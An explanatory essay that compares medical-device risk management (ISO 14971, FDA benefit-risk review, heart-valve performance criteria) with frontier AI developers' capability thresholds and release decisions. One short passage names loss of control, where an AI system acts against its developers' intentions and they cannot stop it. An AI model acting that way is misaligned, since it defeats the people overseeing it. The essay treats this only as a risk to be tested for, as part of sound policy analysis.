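# From dangerous-capability test scores to release decisions: lessons from medical-device risk management

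## Two kinds of release decision: medical devices and frontier AI models

Companies that build frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) test them for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could help someone cause severe harm. They then decide whether to release the model, to whom, and with what safeguards. Medical-device makers face a similar decision. Their products help people but can also injure them, and someone has to approve a release based on incomplete test evidence. Device makers have long had a shared international standard for making this decision, while AI developers began writing release policies only a few years ago, and each company writes its own.

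### Harm, hazard and risk in an infusion pump

An infusion pump pushes fluid, often a drug, into a patient at a rate that a nurse or the patient types in. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, includes "key bounce" in its *Examples of Reported Infusion Pump Problems*. In this fault, the software reads a single keystroke as several, so a nurse enters 10 mL per hour and the pump registers 100. In a case from FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*, the fault appeared only occasionally, so a short bench test could easily have missed it.

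Device makers have fixed terms for what can happen next. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines them in *Medical devices* (2019), usually called ISO 14971.

- **Harm** is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Here it might be a patient who stops breathing after too much painkiller.
- A **hazard** is a potential source of harm: the drug flowing too fast.
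- A **hazardous situation** is a circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to a hazard. A pump that misreads its keys in a storeroom has the fault, but nobody is on the other end of the tube.
- **Risk** combines the probability that harm occurs with the severity of that harm.

Van Vroonhoven's *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971* writes the probability of harm as P = P1 × P2, where P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation arises and P2 is the probability that it then leads to harm. Van Vroonhoven, who convened the working group responsible for the standard, describes the split as helpful but optional. As an invented example, if one infusion in 10,000 runs at ten times the intended rate, and one in 50 of those injures the patient, the probability of harm is one in 500,000 infusions. If the bag instead holds a strong opioid, and one in five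 of those infusions injures the patient, the probability rises to one in 50,000. The pump is the same in both cases, so a test of its keypad would give the same result.

**Residual risk** is the risk that remains after the maker has added safeguards. A maker could add a table of drugs with a maximum rate for each, so that the pump rejects any higher rate. This would stop many tenfold errors. The residual risk would include errors that stay below the maximum and errors involving drugs missing from the table.

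### ISO 14971 in one pass

The current edition is the third, which ISO published in 2019 and has since confirmed. Van Vroonhoven divides the process into six steps.

1. **Plan.** The maker sets out the work for the device's whole life, including the criteria for deciding which risks it will accept. The criteria go in at this point, before anyone has estimated a risk, to help keep the later judgment objective.
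2. **Assess.** Analysis starts from the intended use: which patients, which users, what setting, how the device works. The maker adds the misuse that it can reasonably foresee, then identifies the features that bear on safety, the hazards, and the sequences of events that lead from a hazard to a hazardous situation. It estimates the risk of each such situation, and not only the worst ones, since a milder harm that happens often can be the larger risk. Evaluation is the comparison of those estimates with the criteria in the plan.
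3. **Control.** Where a risk fails the criteria, the maker tries first to design it out, then to add protection such as an alarm or a rate limit, and only then to rely on warnings and training. It verifies that each measure is in place and works, estimates the risk again, and checks that the measure has not created a new one. (Pump alarms are a good example: FDA notes that false alarms can dull users' response to all alarms.) If further reduction is not practicable, the maker may ask whether the benefit outweighs this particular risk. If it does not, the choices are to change the device, narrow its intended use or abandon it.
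4. **Evaluate the overall residual risk.** Every risk can pass individually while the device as a whole remains too dangerous, because several small risks can add up to a large one. The maker therefore sets all of them together against the benefits of the intended use, and tells users about the significant risks that remain.
5. **Review before release.** The maker checks that it carried out the plan and that the overall residual risk is acceptable. People with the proper authority sign the report.
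6. **Keep collecting information.** The maker actively looks for news of unexpected hazards, wrong estimates and better alternatives, and reopens the analysis when it finds them.

The maker returns to step 3 if an evaluation at step 4 fails, and a hospital report can overturn a judgment made years earlier. Pumps show why the last step matters. FDA wrote in its 2014 pump guidance that manufacturers had labeled some reported problems "unknown", and that later analysis traced many of these to design problems that the design process could have corrected.

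### Who judges the device

ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it doesn't specify acceptable levels. The company that makes a pump is therefore the first to judge whether its risks are acceptable, subject to local regulation. For all but the lowest-risk devices, someone outside the company then reviews that judgment.

In the United States, the FDA regulates medical devices, and the depth of its review depends on the device. FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* describes three routes to market. Under 510(k), also called premarket notification, the maker of a low- to moderate-risk device must show that it is as safe and effective as a similar device already legally on sale. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device that have no similar device to be compared with. High-risk devices need premarket approval, for which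 the maker must supply valid scientific evidence of safety and effectiveness for the intended use, according to FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device*. Elastic bandages are exempt from premarket notification, within limits.

Ordinary hospital infusion pumps take the 510(k) route. FDA recommends that their makers present the evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that the pump adequately addresses the hazards of its intended use in its intended setting. The recommendation is not binding, but when makers follow it, reviewers see test results alongside the claims they are meant to support.

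In Europe, organisations called notified bodies certify that products comply with the law. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) requires a notified body to be independent of the manufacturer whose device it assesses. EUPATI's *Notified Bodies and Conformity assessment* lists the manufacturer's risk management file among the documents a notified body reviews, and the body's approval is compulsory for devices in class IIa and above. When the European Commission (2012) proposed replacing the older device rules, it gave tracheal tubes as an example of class IIa and heart valves as an example of class III, the highest class. It also noted that devices underwent this kind of conformity assessment rather than authorisation by a regulator.

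So device makers usually write their own criteria for acceptable risk. Unless the device is very simple, they then have to show their reasoning to someone who did not build it.

### Frontier models and dangerous-capability evaluations

ISO suggests that makers of other products could use its 2019 standard, ISO 14971, as guidance. In June 2026 it published a companion specification, ISO's *Medical devices* (2026), on applying the standard to devices that use machine learning. The specification excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI, so it does not cover the technology behind frontier models even when that technology is part of a medical device. More generally, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most AI-specific risk management standards predate general-purpose systems and address narrow ones.

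"Frontier" is a relative term. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) applies it to general-purpose models and systems that are no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, applies it to models that outperform everything that has been in wide deployment for at least 12 months. Under either definition, a model can stop being frontier without changing, because better models arrive. The label is also an imperfect guide to danger, since a specialised system with poor general scores may still have a dangerous ability in its own field.

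A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. These tests take different forms. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes three that Anthropic used on its 2025 model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic ran trials to see how much novices benefited from access to the model, measured how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions.

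METR compared the policies of twelve companies as they stood in December 2025. The most common concerns were:

- biological weapons, often together with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones;
- cyberattack;
- automated AI research, in which models speed up the development of further models.

Some companies also covered loss of control, where an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. The harm here comes from the model's own conduct, whereas in the first two cases a person does the harm with the model's help. A test therefore has to look for what the model might do as well as what it could teach someone.

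### From test to release

Before testing, a developer works out how a model could plausibly contribute to a catastrophe and describes a capability threshold, the level of ability at which that becomes a serious concern. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical one: the ability to meaningfully assist novices in creating and deploying weapons of mass destruction. The developer then runs its evaluations and compares the results with the threshold. If the model has reached it, the developer applies the safeguards it promised in advance. These might include tightening security around the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), training the model to refuse certain requests, restricting who can use it, and monitoring its use. Many policies then call for an analysis of the residual risk, or a safety case, before release.

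*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes AI companies' policies as nested if-then commitments, in which a company promises to take a certain action if its model has a certain capability. The paper adds that the policies' effectiveness in practice remains largely untested. The policies are also less uniform than this description suggests. All twelve in METR's comparison included safeguards for deployment, but only nine had capability thresholds, and nine stated conditions for halting a deployment.

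A developer can release a model to a small group, run it on its own servers for paying customers, or publish the weights for anyone to download. METR notes that deployment safeguards work only while the developer keeps the weights secure, so publishing them is a much larger step than the other two. Companies often use their most advanced systems internally before releasing them, and Ziosi and colleagues find that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about how they decide on external release.

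The decision to release a frontier AI model rests mostly with the company. An earlier Anthropic policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), gave the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. If they decided to proceed, they would first share that decision with the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Law has begun to shape release decisions for frontier models. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they review their assessments when deciding whether to deploy a model. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for companies to give their reasons for going ahead. But Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that there was no established way to validate a developer's decision to accept risk before release.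 In this respect, a frontier developer was more like a maker of elastic bandages than a maker of infusion pumps.

### A score is not a decision

Both procedures have a criterion, a test, safeguards and a release decision, but they compare different quantities with the criterion. A device maker uses an estimated *risk*, while frontier developers mostly use a measured *ability*, because, as Ziosi and colleagues observe, they mostly rely on capability thresholds to decide what to accept. In device risk management, the closest term for a dangerous capability is "hazard", meaning a potential source of harm. Suppose a model finds exploitable flaws in seven out of ten test programs. That result is evidence of a hazard, but estimating the risk also requires knowing how many people would try to use the model that way, how many would get past the safeguards, how often their attacks would succeed where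 they would otherwise have failed, and how much damage would follow.

A capability threshold may already reflect an estimate of risk. Google DeepMind, for instance, derives its thresholds by identifying the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to follow them. But such a threshold depends on assumptions about users, safeguards and the outside world that may not hold for the model awaiting release, and an outsider who sees only the threshold and the score cannot check those assumptions.

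Scores alone also don't determine the release decision when developers apply their own rules. In 2025, several companies could not rule out that further testing would show a new model to be over a threshold, so they applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. They had to decide on inconclusive evidence, and a different company could have read the same results as permission to release with fewer safeguards.

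A pump maker in that position would have to estimate the harm, describe the risk that remains after safeguards, and judge that risk against a criterion written beforehand. What steps are needed between a model's test score and the decision to release it, and can AI developers adopt any of them from device makers, whose products have an intended use?

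## How device makers set criteria for acceptable risk in advance

Device makers set their criteria before assessing risk because the results could otherwise influence which criteria they choose, as ISO explains in its 2020 guidance on applying ISO 14971. A team that has spent two years on a pump and then finds that it will seriously injure one patient in 50,000 has a strong incentive to decide that this rate is acceptable.

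### From company policy to the plan for one pump

Top management first writes a policy for setting limits on acceptable risk. The policy specifies which products it covers, what to consider, how far to reduce risks, and who approves the limits, but it need not contain any limits itself. The team responsible for a particular pump then follows the policy to write specific criteria into the pump's risk management plan, which it will later apply to its risk estimates. A company can reuse criteria across a family of similar devices.

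ISO lists four things makers should consider when setting criteria, and gives examples of how to turn each into something staff can check.

- Regulation. Some regulators require a device to stay safe when any single part of it fails. The company adopts that requirement as its criterion, counts a software failure as a fault, and tests the device accordingly.
- International standards. One electrical standard limits leakage current, the stray current that can flow through someone touching the device. A maker whose device stays under the limit can presume that this risk is acceptable, unless there is evidence to the contrary, such as injury reports or a recall.
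- The state of the art, meaning what similar products and accepted research show to be achievable. A maker might require its device to survive a drop test at least as well as a comparable one already on sale.
- Stakeholders' concerns. If the public worries about materials taken from cattle, a company can make it a criterion that the design essentially eliminates the risk from them.

Few of these criteria include a probability of harm. An engineer can check leakage current with a meter because the standard already sets a limit based on how much current is dangerous. An AI developer's capability threshold also uses a measurable quantity to stand in for risk, but the electrical limit went through several rounds of international comment and voting.

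The fourth item is the hardest to turn into a limit. ISO notes in the 2019 standard that people's view of a risk depends on its size, but also on whether the exposure seems involuntary, whether someone was negligent, and whether the risk falls on a vulnerable group.

### Splitting the probability of harm in two

For risks that no standard settles, the maker needs to estimate the probability of harm, and can do so by multiplying P1 (the chance of the hazardous situation) by P2 (the chance that it leads to harm). P1 is often itself the product of the probabilities of several steps. In ISO's worked example, the insulation on a wire inside a device cracks (probability 1 in 100) and falls off (1 in 10), the user switches the device on, which makes the bare wire live (1 in 10), and the user then removes the cover (1 in 10). Multiplying these gives a P1 of 1 in 100,000.

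P2 depends on which harm the maker is assessing. In the same example, the exposed user has a 1 in 10 chance of discomfort, a 1 in 100 chance of a burn and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. One hazardous situation therefore produces three risks, with probabilities of 1 in a million, 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100 million. The multiplication is valid only if the steps are independent. If the damaged insulation also makes the device malfunction, and users respond by opening the cover, the true probabilities are higher.

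Many makers then use a matrix to compare each pair of probability and severity with their criteria. ISO offers five bands for each quantity as an example, and leaves the maker to decide which combinations are acceptable. The matrix below uses ISO's bands, but the judgments of acceptability are invented for a hypothetical pump. "Minor" means a temporary injury that needs no medical intervention, "serious" means an injury that does, and "critical" means a permanent or irreversible injury.

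| Probability of harm per infusion | Negligible | Minor | Serious | Critical | Fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (1 in 1,000 or more) | Investigate | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Probable (1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000) | Investigate | Investigate | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Occasional (1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000) | Insignificant | Investigate | Investigate | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
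| Remote (1 in a million to 1 in 100,000) | Insignificant | Insignificant | Investigate | Investigate | Unacceptable |
| Improbable (less than 1 in a million) | Insignificant | Insignificant | Insignificant | Investigate | Investigate |

"Investigate" means that the maker must look for further ways to reduce the risk before it decides.

In the earlier opioid example, the probability of injury was 1 in 50,000 infusions. If the injury needs treatment, that risk falls in the "investigate" region. Suppose that one in 40 of the tenfold errors kills the patient. These errors occur once in 10,000 infusions, so the probability of death is 1 in 400,000. Death is less likely than the injury, but it is unacceptable even at that probability, so the pump has to be changed.

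The maker adds a table of maximum rates for each drug and shows that it stops 99 out of 100 tenfold errors. P1 drops to one in a million. The risk of serious injury falls to 1 in 5 million, which counts as insignificant. The risk of death falls to 1 in 40 million but still needs investigation, because the maker decided in advance not to accept any fatal risk without it.

These results depend heavily on the unit. ISO lets makers express probability per use, per device, per hour or across a population. If a pump delivers 10,000 infusions in its lifetime, the original 1 in 400,000 chance of death per infusion becomes about 1 in 40 per pump. Under the same bands, this change of unit moves the risk from "remote" to "frequent". A maker that fixed the colours of its matrix in advance but not the unit could therefore still change the result considerably by choosing a different unit.

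### Cox's case against the matrix

Cox (2008) argued in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that tables like this one can mislead their users. He calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, possibly less than a tenth.

The problem is partly that each cell covers a wide range. In the pump's matrix, a 1 in 11,000 chance of death gets the same rating as a 1 in 90,000 chance, though the first is about eight times as high.

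A matrix can also rank two risks in the wrong order. Suppose the maker draws the line between minor and serious injuries at ten days of illness. Fault A makes 90 patients in every 100,000 ill for nine days each, or 810 days in total. Fault B makes 11 patients in every 100,000 ill for 11 days each, or 121 days in total. Both faults count as "probable", but A is minor, so the maker investigates it, while B is serious and therefore unacceptable, even though it causes less than a sixth as many days of illness. Cox showed that a matrix can do worse than picking at random when the more frequent risks tend to be the milder ones, as is common in medical devices and elsewhere.

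He also objected that the inputs are subjective. A fault with uncertain consequences has no single severity, so two careful people can rate its severity differently.

One reply is to design the matrix better. Levine (2012) argued in *Improving risk matrices* for logarithmic scales, on which each band is a fixed multiple of the one below. ISO's example probability bands mostly work this way already, with a factor of ten between them. Logarithmic bands limit how far apart two risks in the same middle band can be. They help less with severity, because there is no agreed number of burns that equals one death. Duijm (2015), in *Recommendations on the use and design of risk matrices*, preferred to plot risks on continuous scales instead of sorting them into cells. In its guidance, ISO includes a continuous chart alongside its matrices and asks makers to justify whichever they use for ranking.

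A different reply is that device makers should rely less on the matrix. Van Vroonhoven insists that criteria for acceptable risk must draw on regulations and standards as well as a risk chart. On this view, the matrix is mainly for risks that no regulation or standard covers. This is a fair description of good practice, but it only partly answers Cox, because the risks left for the matrix tend to be unfamiliar ones, for which the maker has the worst estimates.

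Cox's ranking argument matters somewhat less here than in, say, deciding which of 50 bridges to repair first, because a device maker has to deal with every unacceptable risk, whatever its rank. But a risk wrongly rated as acceptable can still go uncorrected.

### When nobody can estimate the probability

The pump example began with an invented figure, one infusion in 10,000 at the wrong rate, which a real maker would struggle to estimate. Engineers call key bounce a systematic fault because it appears whenever a certain combination of conditions occurs and otherwise stays hidden. ISO says there is no agreed method for estimating the probability of such faults. Its other examples of risks whose probability is hard to estimate include sabotage and new hazards that scientists don't yet understand.

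The chance that someone will exploit a security flaw is especially hard to estimate because it depends on motive, money and opportunity. It can rise from "remote" to "every time" once the details are on the internet, so an estimate that was reasonable on the day of release may be badly wrong a week later.

ISO 14971 therefore requires makers to have criteria ready for risks whose probability they cannot estimate. If the maker knows only one of P1 and P2, it can set the other to 1, meaning certainty. Sometimes the risk is negligible even then, and sometimes it is so high that the maker clearly has to reduce it. Between those extremes, the method gives an upper limit but does little to show whether the risk is acceptable. If the maker cannot estimate the overall probability at all, it judges the risk on severity alone. It then tries to prevent the hazardous situation or stop it from leading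 to harm. If neither is possible, it tries to make the harm less severe.

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) built this idea into IEC 62304, its standard for medical-device software. The standard sorts software into three safety classes, A, B and C, and requires more rigorous development work in the higher classes. The original 2006 edition required makers to assume a 100% probability that the software would fail, so they could not get a lower class by arguing that failure was unlikely. Software was in class A if its failure could not injure anyone, class B if it could cause a non-serious injury, and class C if it could cause death or serious injury. According to the software-tool vendor LDRA, makers could lower the class from C to B or from B to A by adding hardware protection outside the software.

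The amendment, IEC's *Medical device software* (2015), made the classes depend on risk as well as severity. The maker still treats the software failure as certain, but before assigning a class it now considers all the protection outside the software, which may be hardware, a separate software system, or a health-care procedure. If the remaining risk is acceptable, the software is in class A, even if the possible harm is death. If not, it is in class B or C, depending on how severe the injury could be.

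For the pump, the maker assumes that the software misreads the keystroke. Suppose a nurse fails to notice the wrong rate on the screen one time in 100, and one in 40 of the resulting overdoses kills the patient. The chance of death is then 1 in 4,000, which is unacceptable in the matrix above, so the software is in class C. The table of maximum rates does not count as a safeguard if it is part of the same software, because the maker has assumed that this software fails. A separate device that cuts off the flow would count.

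Under the convention, a maker can't treat a month of clean tests as proof that a bug is rare, but software that really is very reliable gets no credit for it in classification. The 2015 amendment created a new weakness by letting a nurse's double check help to lower the class. The maker doesn't run the hospital, and a busy nurse may skip the check.

### How far to reduce a risk

Engineers also need criteria for when they can stop reducing a risk. A common rule is to make each risk "as low as reasonably practicable". ISO distinguishes two kinds of practicability. A measure is technically practicable if, regardless of cost, it would work without spoiling the device. Turning down an electrosurgical tool until it no longer cuts would fail this test, and so would adding so many alarms that they confuse the user. A measure is economically practicable if it would not make the device so expensive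 that it became unavailable.

European law uses a different phrase, "as far as possible", and for some years the two openly conflicted. The European edition of the standard, EN ISO 14971:2012, had annexes describing where the international text departed from the EU directives then in force. According to those annexes, the directives did not allow makers to use cost as a reason to stop reducing risk, or to ignore risks they considered negligible. A European maker would therefore have had to keep reducing even the risks marked "insignificant" in the matrix above.

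The European position reflects an understandable concern that the word "reasonably" lets a company weigh patients' injuries against its own costs and decide for itself what is reasonable. But read literally, the European wording requires safety measures without end, because a company can always add another alarm. Price can also affect health, since a pump that a hospital cannot afford does nothing for the patients there.

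The current law, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, limits how far risk must be reduced. It defines "as far as possible" as reducing risk as far as possible *without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio*. This covers the useless surgical tool and the excess alarms, so it has much the same effect as technical practicability. The remaining disagreement, over cost, is narrower than the slogans suggest. ISO does not let a company accept risk to protect its profits either. It lets cost count only as far as it affects people's health, for instance by limiting who can get the device, and adds that economic practicability should not be used to justify unnecessary risk. It remains unsettled whether a safety measure can be ruled out because it would price the device out of reach. ISO's guidance allows that argument, but the European definition does not explicitly provide for it.

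The 2019 edition of ISO 14971 avoids the dispute by letting each company's policy name the approach that local law requires. Van Vroonhoven sees no conflict in content between that edition and the European regulation. He also proposes that where an international standard describes a specific, up-to-date technical solution, a maker that applies it can treat the risk as reduced "as far as possible". This gives engineers a definite target, but only where such a standard exists, and a new kind of product won't have one.

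### Heart valves: a number fixed before the trial

Makers of replacement heart valves use much more definite criteria than a risk matrix provides. Before a trial starts, they know the rate that each major complication must stay below.

According to *The Story of OPC* (Grunkemeier, 2023), FDA proposed randomized trials for new valves at a 1993 workshop. A trade association of device makers proposed comparing each new valve with "objective performance criteria" (OPC), the complication rates of valves that doctors already accepted. FDA included the criteria in its 1994 guidance. The data for the criteria came from published studies and earlier applications to FDA, and covered more than 10,000 patients and 45,000 valve-years (one valve-year is one valve implanted for one year).

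The test uses late complications, which occur more than about a month after surgery. Researchers divide the number of these complications by the total years of follow-up, which assumes the risk stays constant over time. To allow for chance, they then calculate an upper 95% confidence bound on this rate, which must be below twice the OPC for the valve to pass.

The proposal that Grunkemeier quotes called its criteria "arbitrary", and the factor of two did not come from any theory of how much harm is tolerable. But the factor determines how big the trial must be. For a complication with an OPC of 1.2% a year, the trial needs 800 valve-years. In that time, a valve that matches the OPC would produce about 10 events on average, and a valve at the limit of twice the OPC would produce about 19. That difference is large enough that a valve at the limit has only a 5% chance of passing, while a valve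 that matches the OPC has an 80% chance. By the same kind of calculation, a stricter limit of 1.5 times the OPC would require more than three times as many valve-years. The choice of margin therefore depends partly on how much evidence regulators can reasonably ask for.

Medtronic's Avalus valve, made from cow tissue, shows what happens when a product misses a limit. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data (SSED)* (2017) covers 864 patients with implants and 834.2 patient-years of late follow-up. Rates below are percentages per patient-year.

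| Late complication | Events | Observed rate | Upper 95% bound | Limit (2 × OPC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clots that travel in the blood | 14 | 1.7 | 2.55 | 5.0 |
| Clots on the valve | 0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.4 |
| All bleeding | 30 | 3.6 | 4.81 | 2.8 |
| Major bleeding | 21 | 2.5 | 3.55 | 1.8 |
| All leaks around the valve | 5 | 0.6 | 1.18 | 2.4 |
| Major leaks around the valve | 0 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 1.2 |
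| Infection of the heart lining or valve | 11 | 1.3 | 2.11 | 2.4 |

The valve met five limits but missed both limits for bleeding. The observed bleeding rates were too high even before allowing for statistical uncertainty. Klautz, Kappetein and colleagues (2017) had found the same thing in an earlier analysis of the trial, *Safety, effectiveness and haemodynamic performance of a new stented aortic valve bioprosthesis*. They had 459.5 valve-years of data, enough to meet the 400 valve-year minimum in the ISO valve standard they followed. They suggested that many patients might have been taking blood thinners for reasons unrelated to the valve. The trial had left the choice of those drugs to each patient's doctor.

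FDA approved the valve in July 2017. It concluded that detailed analyses of the bleeding did not point to the valve as a direct cause, and that the probable benefits outweighed the probable risks. It also noted that all the bleeding events were related to blood thinners or similar drugs, but this is weak evidence because the study's figures included only events of that kind. The broader explanation is still plausible.

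So a limit set in advance made the failure obvious, though it did not decide the outcome by itself. Anyone can now compare FDA's reasons with the numbers. If Medtronic had chosen its criteria after the trial, it could have left bleeding out of them.

The table also shows how little a trial of this size can reveal about rare harms. Its upper bound of zero for clots on the valve is an artefact of the formula. With no events in 834 patient-years, a standard calculation for rare events gives an upper bound of about 0.36%, just below the limit of 0.4%. One clot would have raised it to about 0.57%, and the valve would have failed the criterion. *Safety, Effectiveness, and Hemodynamic Performance of the Bovine Pericardium Organic Valvular Bioprosthesis* compared another valve's results with a newer version of the criteria and found that a single clot put that valve over the recommended value when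 implanted in the aortic position.

The criteria changed as valves improved. A working group met in 2012 to revise them for ISO, using data from 1999 onwards. According to Grunkemeier, the revision lowered every OPC and set separate values for the aortic and mitral positions. It also dropped two of the seven complication categories, "all bleeding" and "all leaks", but kept major bleeding and major leaks. The test became easier in one respect, because a new valve's observed rate now only has to be below twice the OPC, with no confidence bound.

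Grunkemeier's evidence that the approach works is striking but thin. He reports that only one approved valve has ever been taken off the market because of complications after surgery. That valve was never put through the OPC test, because its maker got it approved as a supplement to an earlier application, and a later analysis showed that it would have failed. This is a single case, and most valves that pass might have been safe anyway. But it suggests that a good criterion is of limited use if a product can reach the market without being tested against it.

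The method also needs a history of similar products. There was much less history to draw on when surgeons began to insert valves through a catheter, without opening the chest. In *Considerations and recommendations for the introduction of objective performance criteria*, Head, Mylotte and colleagues (2016) supported using preset criteria for new generations of these valves in high-risk patients. For lower-risk patients and new uses, they recommended that US approval rely on randomized trials for now.

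## How device makers weigh remaining risk against benefit

Device makers may argue that a benefit justifies a risk only when they have no practicable way left to reduce that risk. Otherwise, they could use a device's benefit to excuse almost any defect. A hospital would rather have a pump with a bad keypad than no pump, so without this rule the maker might never fix the keypad.

### Safer design before warnings

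ISO ranks safer design first, protective measures second and information for users third, because they are generally effective in that order. For example, a software failure in a ventilator, a machine that breathes for a patient, could push air into the patient's airway at too high a pressure. The maker could choose a blower that can't reach a dangerous pressure, add a valve that releases excess pressure, or tell hospitals to use only the maker's own breathing hose. The blower protects every patient, whatever the software does, but the valve has to open at the right moment, and the instruction depends on staff who may never have read it.

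Sometimes a device maker can't eliminate a hazard through design. An X-ray machine always scatters some radiation, so its maker has to rely on lead shields and aprons, and on telling staff how much radiation reaches each part of the room.

To check that a warning works, the maker may have to watch people use the device. The maker must also look for new risks that its safety measures create. A software change that fixes one problem can disable a safeguard elsewhere in the program. An interface that prevents mistakes by limiting what users can do may also stop them from intervening in an emergency.

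### When a benefit can justify a risk

A team that usually includes medical experts weighs the remaining risk against the expected benefit to health. The team also has to ask whether patients could get the same benefit from something less risky.

Some devices are easy to judge. Electrosurgical tools occasionally burn patients even when they meet the relevant standard, but surgeons need them, and ISO treats the benefit as clearly greater than the risk. Cochlear implants, which restore some hearing, are harder to judge because parts of them have to work inside the patient's head for decades, and no maker can test them for that long before release. The maker can run accelerated tests for particular kinds of failure, then weigh the remaining chance of failure against the hearing the patient may gain. ISO notes that the benefit outweighs the risk for some implants but not others.

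ISO gives no formula for weighing risk against benefit because it considers the analysis too specific to each product. It also warns that the benefit can be as hard to estimate as the risk. For example, a treatment may relieve pain but leave the patient less mobile, and people disagree about whether pain or reduced mobility is worse. If the risk is significant and the benefit very uncertain, the maker has to run a simulation or a clinical study before exposing more patients to the device.

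### Why acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable device

Suppose the maker of the infusion pump finds 30 unrelated faults, each of which seriously injures one patient in every 2 million infusions. In the pump's risk matrix, each fault is "improbable" and its risk is insignificant. Together, the faults seriously injure about one patient in every 67,000 infusions. The maker would have to investigate a single fault that injured patients at that rate.

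That sum works because every fault leads to the same level of harm. A maker can't add burns to deaths, and some of its probabilities will come from years of data while others are guesses. ISO therefore says makers cannot calculate overall residual risk by adding up the individual risks.

Risks also interact. For example, two sensible instructions for X-ray staff are never to leave an unconscious patient unattended, in case the patient falls off the table, and to stand behind a protective screen while taking the image. Staff may be unable to do both. Warnings that work individually can confuse users when there are too many. Van Vroonhoven also describes a single safeguard that controls two independent risks, so that both return at once if it fails.

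To look for such problems, makers can plot every residual risk on one matrix and see whether many sit close to the limit, compare the device with similar products, or bring in specialists who did not help design it. ISO does not prefer any one of these methods, and accepts that the conclusion will rest on expert judgment.

The 2019 edition of ISO 14971 changed how device makers evaluate overall residual risk. Under the previous edition, makers first compared this risk with their criteria and, if it failed, could then consider the benefits. Van Vroonhoven explains that nobody was sure which criteria to use in the first comparison, whether benefits could count in it, or which individual risks to include. Makers now always evaluate the overall residual risk in relation to the benefits of the intended use, in a single step, and must put the method and criteria in the plan beforehand. Individual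 risks still go through two steps, with benefits considered only if a risk fails its criteria.

The new rule is stricter for devices that do little good. Previously, a device with modest risks might have passed without anyone asking how it helped patients. But the rule also gives more leeway to makers who are optimistic about their product, because they no longer have to judge the total risk separately from the benefits. Setting the method in advance limits this leeway only if the method is more specific than "our experts will decide."

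Makers must also disclose significant residual risks, such as the reddened skin that can follow radiation therapy. Van Vroonhoven distinguishes these disclosures, which help doctors and patients decide whether to use the device, from warnings to users about how to avoid harm.

### What FDA weighs

FDA makes its own benefit-risk judgment for high-risk devices and new kinds of device. US law requires it to weigh the probable benefit to health against the probable risk of injury or illness. The FDA guidance *Factors to Consider When Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approval* (2019), first issued in 2012, explains how FDA does this. By this stage, the maker should have designed the device to give the most benefit for the least risk.

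FDA reviewers consider how much patients improve, how likely each patient is to improve, and how long the improvement lasts. They weigh size and likelihood together, so a large benefit can outweigh the risks even if few patients get it, while a small benefit may need to reach many patients. Duration matters partly because repeating a treatment can bring new risks each time.

Reviewers consider how severe each harm is, how often it happens, and whether it is temporary or permanent. They also count complications of the procedure, such as a reaction to the anaesthetic, as harms. They then consider the combined effect of all the harms on the patient.

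The FDA generally counts a benefit or risk as "probable" only if valid scientific evidence supports it, so it excludes theoretical harms. An AI developer that adopted this rule would have to decide whether a test score is enough evidence of risk for a harm that has never happened.

Counting outcomes doesn't settle how much each one matters. In one of FDA's hypothetical examples, doctors use a blood test to help decide whether women with a suspicious mammogram need an immediate biopsy. In a study of 400 women, 225 get a result that correctly indicates they can wait, and three who have cancer get the same result. That is 75 avoided biopsies for every delayed diagnosis, but this ratio gives both outcomes equal weight. FDA would want more information about the trade-off, would probably consult outside advisers, and might refuse approval.

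Whether FDA approves a device can depend on the alternatives available to patients. FDA rejected an implanted heart-failure monitor that saved patients about three days in hospital, because implanting it required a two-day stay and similar devices worked as well without the procedure. It approved a device that seemed to work only as well as the standard treatment for a rare and rapidly fatal cancer, because the device's side effects were less severe.

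FDA also considers how much risk patients are willing to take. It calls a risk unreasonable if no set of reasonable patients would endure it for the probable benefit. On its own, that test would allow a device that most patients would refuse, if some reasonable patients wanted it. The test makes more sense for an implant, where the same person takes the risk and gets the benefit, than for a product that endangers bystanders.

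### How much uncertainty FDA accepts

FDA's estimates can be too high or too low. A trial may be poorly designed, or its patients may differ from those who will use the device. If patients can tell they are getting the real treatment, a placebo effect can look like a benefit.

Under its main benefit-risk guidance, FDA generally tolerates more uncertainty when a new technology addresses an unmet need, especially if patients have few other options. *Consideration of Uncertainty in Making Benefit-Risk Determinations* is a companion guidance on how FDA treats that uncertainty. FDA may even approve a device whose benefit is very small and quite uncertain if no other treatment exists and the probable benefits outweigh the probable risks. It can then require the maker to keep studying the device after release. Patients treated in the meantime bear the risk that the early estimates were wrong.

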